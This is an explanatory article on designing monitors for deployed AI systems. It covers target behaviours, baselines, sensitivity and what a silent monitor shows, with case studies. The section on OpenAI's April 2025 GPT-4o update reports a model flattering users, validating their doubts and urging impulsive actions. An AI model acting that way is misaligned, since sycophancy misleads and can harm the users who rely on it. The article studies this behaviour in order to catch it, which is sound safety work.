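# Choosing what to monitor in deployed AI systems: target behaviours, baselines and tested alarms

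## What a monitor is made of and what its silence shows

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring how it behaves once people have begun to use it. It complements pre-release tests, which cover a limited set of inputs under controlled conditions. Real users send requests that no tester thought of, the system may answer the same request differently on different days, and the rules for what counts as a right answer can change. Operators therefore record many figures after release, such as response times, error codes, user ratings and the share of requests that the system refuses. Serious failures still occur while all these figures look normal, so operators need to know what they can conclude from normal figures.

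*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters at least partial working operation, so a trial with a few hundred customers counts. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. A team can meet that definition without having decided which failure it wants to catch. A monitor in the narrower sense turns measurements into warnings, so it needs parts beyond the measurement itself.

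### The parts of a monitor

Suppose a company's support chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day and wrongly denies a refund in 200 of them (0.2%). A monitor for this chatbot begins with a target behaviour, the specific failure it is meant to detect. The behaviour must be described exactly enough for two reviewers to agree on whether a given conversation is a case of it. Here the description might be "the chatbot refuses a refund that the company's written policy grants".

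The next part of a monitor is a metric, the number it computes from production data. People can't read 100,000 conversations a day, so the operator might use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria. The metric could then be the share of conversations that the judge marks as wrongful refund denials. Counting all refund denials, rightful or wrongful, would be cheaper, but that count is a proxy, a metric that stands in for a harm the operator doesn't measure directly.

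A metric needs a baseline, the value or distribution that the operator compares the current figure to. A day on which the assistant denies 3% of refund requests is unremarkable if the rate is usually between 2.5% and 3.5%, but alarming if it has never passed 1%.

The alarm rule is the condition on the metric that triggers a warning, for instance a denial share above 4% on two consecutive days. A silence is a period in which the monitor raises no alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) states such a rule formally for medical prediction models. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop the user will accept. The monitor tests the hypothesis M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against the alternative M₀ − M₁ > τ. It computes a statistic from the pre-deployment and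 current data and rejects the first hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a critical value. Otherwise, in the paper's notation, it accepts. Accepting corresponds to silence, and a test too weak to detect a drop will accept almost regardless of whether performance has fallen.

The last part of a monitor is the response, which is what people or machines do when the alarm goes off. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It found that changing the intervention triggered by the alarm improved the outcome even when the rest of the monitor stayed the same, which is a reason to treat the response as part of the monitor. Even so, in the study's main tests, on strong robot policies, there was no evidence that any family of monitors did better overall than never intervening. Comparing the monitors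 only with random alarms would have hidden this, because even a decoy monitor that the experimenters had deliberately inverted beat random alarms of the same frequency in all four test settings.

*Policy Cards* (2025) gives a written example of most of these parts, for an AI agent that triages incoming patients. Its detectors trigger when the agent's confidence falls below 0.8, when any vital sign is missing, or when intake takes more than 300 seconds. A clinical governance board reviews the monitoring every 14 days, and certain events, such as the agent issuing a diagnosis on its own, trigger a plan to roll back the change. The card also sets a target of 0.9 for escalation precision, the fraction of escalations that clinicians afterwards judge warranted. This figure covers only the alarms that fired, so it could stay at 0.9 even if the agent stopped escalating half of the patients who needed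 it.

### Labels, error rates and drift

To find the patients whom the agent missed, someone has to find out what was true in cases where nothing happened. A label is the correct answer or verified outcome for a case, used to judge the system's output. For the refund assistant, the label is the finding of a reviewer who has looked up the order and read the policy. Labels are scarce in monitoring. Dolin and colleagues note that after deployment they often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

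With labelled cases, an operator can calculate a monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. A case may be a single conversation or a week of conversations, so an operator who reports either figure has to say which.

Two monitors can have the same false-positive rate but differ widely in sensitivity, so an operator who checks only for false alarms cannot tell them apart. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built a deliberately simple monitor that follows a language model's output step by step and raises an alarm as soon as a safety score drops below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled examples to hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level. In one experiment, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Mistral-7B-Instruct,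 a small model that solved only 26% of the problems. With a score from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong solutions at a false-positive rate near 30%. With the small model's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes no extra computation, it caught about 50% at the same false-positive rate.

Error figures also go out of date, because the world in which someone measured them moves. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers:

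- Drift in inputs: after Christmas, many more customers ask the refund assistant about gifts that somebody else bought.
- Drift in outputs: after a model update, the assistant refuses more often in reply to the same questions.
- Concept drift, a change in which answer is correct for a given input: the company extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, and a refusal on day 45 that was right last month is now wrong.

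The medical literature divides the subject slightly differently. Dolin and colleagues call a change in patient demographics "covariate shift" and the seasonal rise and fall of influenza "label shift", and they say new medical guidelines can produce concept drift. Label shift is a change in how often each true outcome occurs, not in the system's outputs.

Some drift is harmless; the gift questions, for example, may be easy ones. Harmful shift is drift that raises the rate of the target behaviour above a stated tolerance, and the refund assistant's operator most needs to know about this kind.

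### What silence is worth

Suppose the operator sets the tolerance at 0.4%, twice the usual rate of wrongful denials, and the monitor reports once a week. This week it raised no alarm. How likely is it that the rate is above 0.4% anyway?

Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates a probability before a piece of evidence to the probability after it, gives the answer. Write p for the prior probability of a failure (here, a week above tolerance), s for the monitor's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. Then

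P(failure given silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the prior probability that the assistant is failing in a given week is 10%, and the monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. In 1,000 such weeks, the assistant is failing in 100, and the monitor flags 90 of those and stays silent in 10. It also flags 45 of the 900 good weeks and stays silent in 855. The assistant is therefore failing in 10 of the 865 silent weeks, so a silent week lowers the operator's estimate of the probability of failure from 10% to about 1.2%.

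If the sensitivity is instead 5%, the monitor is silent in 95 of the failing weeks and, as before, in 855 of the good ones. Of these 950 silent weeks, 95 are failing, which is 10%, the same as the share of failing weeks overall. The operator learns nothing from the silence, although the dashboard looks the same as it did with the better monitor.

| Sensitivity | Probability of failure after silence | Probability of failure after an alarm |
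|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 69% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

*Prior probability of failure 10%, false-positive rate 5%.*

If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the probability of failure after silence may lie anywhere from 0 to 10.5%. The upper end is above the starting point because silence multiplies the odds of failure by (1 − s)/(1 − f). When a monitor goes off less often during failures than in normal operation (s < f), its silence slightly raises the probability of failure. This can happen if the refund assistant also takes complaints and a faulty update makes it turn them away, because a monitor that counts complaints is then least likely to go off during the failure.

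The prior probability of failure matters as well. In the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, 74% of the solutions were wrong to begin with. At a false-positive rate of 30%, silence from the better monitor lowers the chance of a wrong solution to about 29%, and silence from the weaker one lowers it to about 67%. Even with a respectable sensitivity, a monitor's silence is not reassuring when failure was the likely outcome. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a more reassuring case, a monitor for a neural network that handles perception. In 100 difficult test runs, the network broke its safety requirement 31 times without giving any internal sign of it, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31. The false-positive rate in normal operation was, with 95% confidence, no higher than 3.6%. If the prior probability of failure were 10%, silence from this monitor would lower it to about 0.7%. The paper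 separates a "specification gap" from a failure of the monitor, which is useful to the engineer who has to repair it, but a miss from either source counts the same when interpreting a silence.

Waiting longer does not necessarily help. With 90% sensitivity, a second silent week would lower the 1.2% to about 0.1% if the failure persists and the monitor gets a fresh chance to detect it each week. Often the monitor gets no fresh chance. An LLM judge that misclassifies one kind of refusal will do so every week, and with a sensitivity of 5%, a hundred silent weeks still leave the probability at 10%. A very long silence can even suggest that the monitor has stopped working. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% should give a false alarm about once in twenty good weeks and has only a 7% chance of giving none in a good year, so after a silent year the operator should check that it is still running.

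### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators met the same problem decades ago and use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from a guideline by the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which the European Union, Japan and the United States align their drug-testing requirements. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the US edition. The European Medicines Agency's page for the guideline, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, lists it as the version in force.

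Finding a difference between two treatments proves that a trial could detect one, but finding no difference leaves open whether it could. Suppose a company wants to show that its new drug is no worse than an established one. The two groups of patients do equally well, and the company declares success. But they would also have done equally well if neither drug had worked in that trial, perhaps because the patients did not take their pills or were getting better anyway. The guideline lists conditions, including depression, anxiety and angina, in which drugs known to work regularly fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials.

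The same argument applies to side effects, which are the closest parallel to monitoring. If patients on a drug and patients on placebo suffer a given harm equally often, this is evidence that the drug doesn't cause the harm only if the trial would have detected it had the drug caused it. FDA therefore recommends that such a study ordinarily include a third group given a treatment known to cause the harm. If the harm shows up in that group, the trial was able to detect it. The equivalent for a monitor is a known failure case, meaning a past, constructed or injected example of the target behaviour, which the operator uses to measure the monitor's sensitivity.

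The guideline also points out that a company that needs to show a difference has a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because sloppiness hides differences. The incentive is weaker when the company wants to show no difference, because sloppiness then works in its favour. The operator of a deployed system is usually in this second position. It hopes the monitor stays silent, and a monitor that has stopped detecting some of its target behaviours will raise fewer alarms.

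The parallel is imperfect because a trial has a protocol and an end date, while a monitor keeps running as the monitored system changes. Even for trials, under the guideline, evidence of past sensitivity counts only if the new trial closely resembles the old ones in design and conduct. A monitor last tested before the latest model update has weaker evidence of sensitivity than such a trial. The monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) call for operators to set tolerances for both kinds of error, and to recalibrate baselines and alarm triggers at fixed intervals and after every model update or large shift in the data.

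### A strong claim and a defensible one

Monitoring without a specified target and a tested baseline can still reveal problems. A baseline is tested if somebody has measured both its normal variation and the monitor's response to known failures. An engineer who sees the average length of the refund assistant's replies double overnight, and reads fifty of them, may discover a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

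If an alarm would raise the probability that the target behaviour is present, silence must lower it, even if only slightly, because the prior probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after an alarm and after silence. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, explains that a missing observation may be strong or very weak evidence of absence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce it.

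Without a target behaviour and a tested baseline, a monitor's silence supports no stated conclusion. Sensitivity is the share of real failures the monitor catches, so it can't be measured until a target behaviour defines what counts as a failure. The false-positive rate depends on how much the metric moves when nothing is wrong, which is unknown without a tested baseline. If both sensitivity (s) and the false-positive rate (f) are unknown, the formula above can give any answer from 0 to 100%.

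When a monitor's sensitivity is unknown, how much its silence lowers the probability of failure depends on what one assumes about that sensitivity. A Bayesian can still get a definite result by treating every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. With a false-positive rate of 5%, silence then lowers the probability of failure from 10% to 5.5%. A colleague who suspects that the monitor cannot detect this particular failure will stay near 10% after the same silence, and nobody can tell from the monitoring data which of them is right.

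Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* also criticises the probabilistic account, on which absence of evidence counts when one would strongly expect to find the evidence. Brewer objects that scientists who study the deep past argue from missing traces even where they had little hope of finding any. He defends the practice on pragmatic grounds, because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses on which the main one depends. The objection has limited force against Bayes' rule, which requires only that an alarm be more likely with a failure than without one, even if it is unlikely in both cases. Brewer's attention to auxiliary hypotheses is still useful to an operator, because any conclusion drawn from a monitor's silence depends on them, for example that the logs are complete or that the LLM judge would recognise a wrongful refusal.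 A geologist cannot rerun an ice age to see what traces it would have left, but the operator of the refund assistant can test the monitor directly by putting a hundred wrongful refusals through it and counting the alarms.

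## Specifying the behaviour to watch for

Before an operator can put a hundred wrongful refusals through a monitor, somebody has to decide which refusals are wrongful. Practitioners often get stuck at this point. Rao and colleagues based their report partly on three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a large one with 157 participants. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, and the team sorted excerpts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

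- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of what users get.
- Security: where attackers and misusers could exploit the system.
- Compliance: whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: whether the system's wide downstream effects promote human flourishing.

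Unclear targets were a bigger problem in some categories than in others. The challenges that participants and papers raised about functionality were more about how to monitor than what to monitor, while the reverse was true for compliance. Wrongful refund denials are a functionality problem, and the refund assistant's operator has a head start because the company has a written refund policy. But the finding rests on what people chose to raise in discussions and papers, which is weak evidence of how often a monitor fails because its target is unclear. A team can also know roughly what it wants to catch without being able to count it.

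### From a harm to a countable event

The specification starts with the person who suffers the harm. Here that is a customer who returns a jacket on day 20 of a 30-day return period and doesn't get her $60 back. Refunds the assistant grants by mistake hurt the company instead, so they are a separate target behaviour with its own monitor. If one metric covered both, an update that made the assistant stricter could increase wrongful refusals and reduce mistaken refunds without changing the total.

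The next step is to say what the system does that causes the harm. A description such as "The chatbot refuses a refund that the company's written policy grants" can leave it unclear whether some real conversations count. In one, the chatbot says it can't handle refunds and gives the customer a phone number. In another, it demands a receipt that the policy doesn't require, and the customer gives up. In a third, it refuses, then corrects itself two messages later. The company might decide that the first two count, because the customer leaves without the refund, and that the third doesn't.

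To test the description, the operator can have two reviewers independently mark the same 200 conversations. When the behaviour is rare, the overall percentage of agreement overstates how consistent the reviewers are. If each reviewer marked a random 2% of the conversations as wrongful denials, they would still agree on about 96% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the conversation. A more useful measure is how often both reviewers marked a conversation that at least one of them marked. The operator then needs to revise the description so that it settles the cases they disagreed on.

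The operator also has to choose the unit of observation, meaning what counts as one case. Suppose the assistant sends an average of five replies per conversation. Of its 100,000 daily conversations, 20,000 include a refund request, and the assistant refuses 600 of these, 200 of them wrongly. Some customers protest and get the same refusal, so those 200 conversations contain 300 wrongful replies. Over a week, 350,000 different customers write in. The week's 1,400 conversations with a wrongful refusal involve 1,050 of these customers, because some come back and are wrongly refused again.

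| What the operator counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 wrongful replies a day | 500,000 replies | 0.06% |
| 200 conversations with a wrongful denial a day | 100,000 conversations | 0.2% |
| 1,050 wrongly denied customers a week | 350,000 customers | 0.3% |
| 200 conversations with a wrongful denial a day | 20,000 refund requests | 1% |
| 200 conversations with a wrongful denial a day | 600 refusals | 33% |

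The assistant behaves identically in every row, but a manager will probably do nothing if told 0.06% and call a meeting if told 33%.

Single messages are a sensible unit for harms that one reply can do, such as an insult. The conversation is a better unit for refunds, because the customer's request usually succeeds or fails by the end of it. Harms that build up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, call for counting users. For an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, the unit may have to be the whole sequence of actions. If the refund assistant could issue payments, it might correctly tell a customer that her refund is approved but attach the payment to somebody else's order, and a reviewer who read only the messages would miss the error.

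The denominator, the number the operator divides by, needs as much thought as the unit. After Christmas, refund requests might double to 40,000 a day while the total number of conversations stays the same. If the assistant still gets 1% of requests wrong, the rate per conversation doubles to 0.4% although the assistant is no worse at its job. The rate per request better shows whether the assistant has deteriorated, while the rate per conversation more closely reflects how many people it hurts. Dividing by refusals is risky because a bad update could triple both rightful and wrongful refusals, leaving the wrongful share at 33% while 600 people a day lose money.

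Some wrongful denials matter more than others, so the specification needs severity grades. The lowest grade could cover denials that the customer gets reversed on a second attempt, the middle grade losses of up to $100, and the highest grade larger losses or denials of refunds that consumer law guarantees. If 150 of the day's 200 cases are in the lowest grade, 45 in the middle and 5 in the highest, a fault that doubled the highest-grade cases would raise the total only from 200 to 205. The operator would probably miss that change unless it counted the highest grade separately.

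Then comes the tolerated rate. The earlier figure of 0.4% of conversations might have a practical basis, for example that the company's refund team can reopen and repair about 400 cases a day. Beyond that number, customers stay out of pocket. (An alarm threshold is a separate figure, which also has to allow for chance variation.)

Last, the specification names the decision an alarm triggers and who takes it. Another complaint from the NIST workshops was that nobody knew the plan once a monitor had found an anomaly. For the refund assistant, the head of customer service could send all refund requests to human staff until engineers have checked the latest update. Writing the decision down also tests the earlier steps, because if no value of the metric would lead anyone to act, the operator has picked the wrong metric or behaviour.

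The specification can be short, as in this example: "A case is a conversation in which a customer asks for a refund that the written policy grants and leaves without it because of what the assistant said or did. We count cases per week, by severity grade, as a share of all conversations and of refund requests. We tolerate cases in up to 0.4% of all conversations. Above that, the head of customer service moves refund requests to human staff."

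### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. By April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process did not measure it. On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

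The update had passed several kinds of test. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. The A/B test suggested that people liked the model, but their approval was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, and the company had not yet added its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, to that process.

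Some people noticed anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. The new version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates, and users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Three employees said that the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had favourable figures despite a few people's unease, and it went with the figures. A measured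 sycophancy rate with an agreed limit might have changed the decision, although managers who wanted the launch could have overruled that as well.

Users complained as soon as the update was out. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

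So complaints and a general look at early usage exposed the fault within three days, without a specified target. They worked less well on milder forms of the same behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI's evaluations had shown the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding but not its increased sycophancy, and the company didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

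Altman and other executives had been getting strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, so the company did not see how many conversations involved it.

OpenAI promised changes in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would adjust its training, its system prompts and the way it collected user feedback. The second, on 2 May, gave more detail on the release process. OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations, and behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy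 or the testers' judgement. The company also planned to offer some users an optional early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations. Sycophancy tests were already feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

### Defining the category first

By October 2025 OpenAI was working in the opposite order. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process that maps the types of potential harm before measuring them. For each area, the company wrote a guide to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond, and outside mental-health experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then estimated how common the conversations were.

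| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | no figure |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | no figure | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

As with refunds, the unit affects how common the problem appears. The rate for psychosis and mania is seven times higher by user than by message, and the user rate amounts to about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. The two published rates for suicide can't be converted into each other because they differ in definition as well as in unit. Only the message count includes implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

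These rates describe the people who write to ChatGPT. The target behaviour would be a bad response to one of those people, and OpenAI published only relative changes in how often that happens in live use. It estimated that a recent update had cut the responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations, by 65% for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so a reader who wants to know how many people got a harmful answer needs the absolute rate.

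Clinicians who judged whether individual responses were desirable agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. These figures cover agreement on the quality of responses, not on whether a user shows signs of mania. The requirement that two reviewers agree on what counts as a case is a matter of degree, and when they disagree this often, a small change in the measured rate may reflect who did the rating.

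The definitions also let OpenAI test an earlier model for the same behaviour. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI ran on the 15 August and October versions of its default model. On the mental-health set, an LLM judge found that the August version avoided disallowed content in 27% of cases and the October version in 93%. For emotional reliance, the figures were 51% and 98%. The August scores are low partly because OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The results still establish that the August model had a weakness that the tests available at its launch could not have revealed.

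Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range is the share of people who are vulnerable, whereas the 0.07% is the share of users whose messages showed signs in a given week, so the two figures are compatible. The criticism is about which group to watch. A user whom the chatbot is gradually leading into a delusion may show no recognisable sign for weeks. OpenAI calls its rates initial estimates that may change materially, because the conversations are so rare that small differences in method affect the result, and cautions that later figures may not be comparable.

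### Choosing among targets

OpenAI chose to start with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental-health emergencies with intense and serious symptoms. It gave depression a lower priority because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form.

An operator can make the same kind of choice more explicit by estimating how much harm a monitor would prevent:

harm prevented per week = cases per week × harm per case × share of cases the monitor catches × share of the harm that a response can still undo.

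For the refund assistant, the estimates might look like this:

| Target behaviour | Cases per week | Harm per case | Caught | Undone | Harm prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund denial | 1,400 | $40 | 80% | 90% | $40,320 |
| Curt or rude reply | 7,000 | $1 | 90% | 50% | $3,150 |
| Wrong delivery date | 3,500 | $5 | 30% | 50% | $2,625 |
| Disclosure of another customer's address | 2 | $5,000 | 50% | 10% | $500 |

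Wrongful denials come first by a wide margin, so moderate errors in the estimates wouldn't change their rank. Disclosing an address is by far the worst single event in the table, but it ranks last, mainly because it is rare and the disclosure can't be undone. A low score for the ability to act is a reason to prevent the behaviour, for instance with a filter that blocks any reply containing an address from someone else's account. The operator would still want to know if the filter failed, so it makes sense to monitor the gravest harms whatever their score.

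The detectability column can also mislead. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Wrong delivery dates are harder to detect than rude replies because someone has to compare each promised date with the day the parcel arrived. If the company linked its delivery records to the chat logs and caught 90% of the wrong dates, that row would rise to $7,875 and rank above rudeness. For a behaviour that nobody has monitored before, even the number of cases is a guess until someone reads a random sample of conversations.

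Teams have to choose what to monitor, because monitoring too much and monitoring too little can both cause problems. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In two of the groups, participants said that extensive monitoring overwhelmed them with false positives. One team now treats a shift as important only when several signals change together, such as missing input values and the model's predictions. Another team had a gap in its monitoring and found after a few months that a faulty filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

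Filling in a table like the one above takes knowledge that isn't in the logs. In five of the seven groups, at least some of the knowledge of what counted as a correct output was only in people's heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, meaning the team heard about odd outputs when someone in the company happened to see them. Colleagues in different roles also disagreed about correctness. A data scientist might call a model correct if its predictions match the true frequency of an event, while a manager might judge it by whether it triggers the desired number of actions. At the refund company, engineers may regard a refusal on day 35 as correct because the policy says 30 days, although the service desk has always made an exception for regular customers. Whoever writes the specification has to state whose standard applies.

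Engineers also need context to act on an alarm. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies on monitoring that uses information from outside the model. They give the example of a website whose model predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alert goes off. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers is temporarily skewing the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If the input data are corrupt, the pipeline needs repair. To tell which has happened, the engineer needs the campaign calendar, market information and the pipeline's error logs. Teams often keep such knowledge, and the reasons for their alert rules, in chat threads and personal notes, where the next person on call won't find them.

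### Monitoring plans in law

Regulators of high-stakes AI have begun to ask for some of this in writing. Draft guidance that the US FDA issued in January 2025 recommended that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control the risks of an AI-enabled medical device describe their monitoring plan when they apply to market the device. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and some of those in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A refund chatbot would normally be in neither group.

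The duty to have a plan is more settled than what the plan must contain. The Act's 2024 text called for a binding template by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act to require guidance from the European Commission instead. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, gives the deadline as 2 September 2027 and describes the accompanying template as voluntary.

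According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, both later than originally planned. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. Both sources can be right, because the monitoring duties are in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements. If so, some manufacturers must already have a monitoring plan, a year before the Commission's guidance is due and two years before the requirements that the plan is meant to check take effect.

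## When the measured number and the harm come apart

Once the target behaviour is specified, someone has to choose a number to represent it. The refund assistant's specification covers conversations in which a customer leaves without a refund that the policy grants. The logs contain refusals, complaints, ratings and requests for a human agent, but they don't mark those conversations. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which they can't observe directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning whether its score measures what people take it to measure. A complaint count can be exact and still have poor construct validity as a measure of wrongful refusals.

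Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They found that monitoring relies heavily on proxies such as drift scores, LLM judges' verdicts and error rates, because labels are scarce. They judged existing approaches to be better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production.

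### Health spending as a measure of health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

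The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later spending and medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

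The developer had trained the software to predict medical spending, and it did that well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. The paper suggests several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

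A monitor that compared predicted with actual spending would not have raised an alarm, even if it had reported the two groups separately, because the error was in the choice of label. Spending seemed a reasonable label because sicker patients cost more on average, but two metrics can correlate well overall and still lead to quite different decisions about who gets help. The researchers trained one model to predict spending and another to predict active chronic illnesses, and each did reasonably well at the other's task. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the first model's highest-risk group and 26.7% of the second's.

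The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. An illness enters the record only after a diagnosis, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their needs too. The study's blood-pressure and laboratory measurements don't depend on a diagnosis, and they support the same conclusion.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried changing only the training label, to one that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

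### Test questions that measure the wrong behaviour

Some operators periodically ask their system a fixed set of questions and score the answers. They know the right answers in advance, which avoids the shortage of labels, but the score is only as valid as the questions and the marking.

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions. The researchers initially asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* and other press reports covered the result.

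Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". They then tested 500 composite numbers, and the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that it had never been able to do the task.

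A later version of the study added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite". The March score need not reflect skill, because a rule that uses only the last digit would do equally well. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right, or roughly 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to block such shortcuts.

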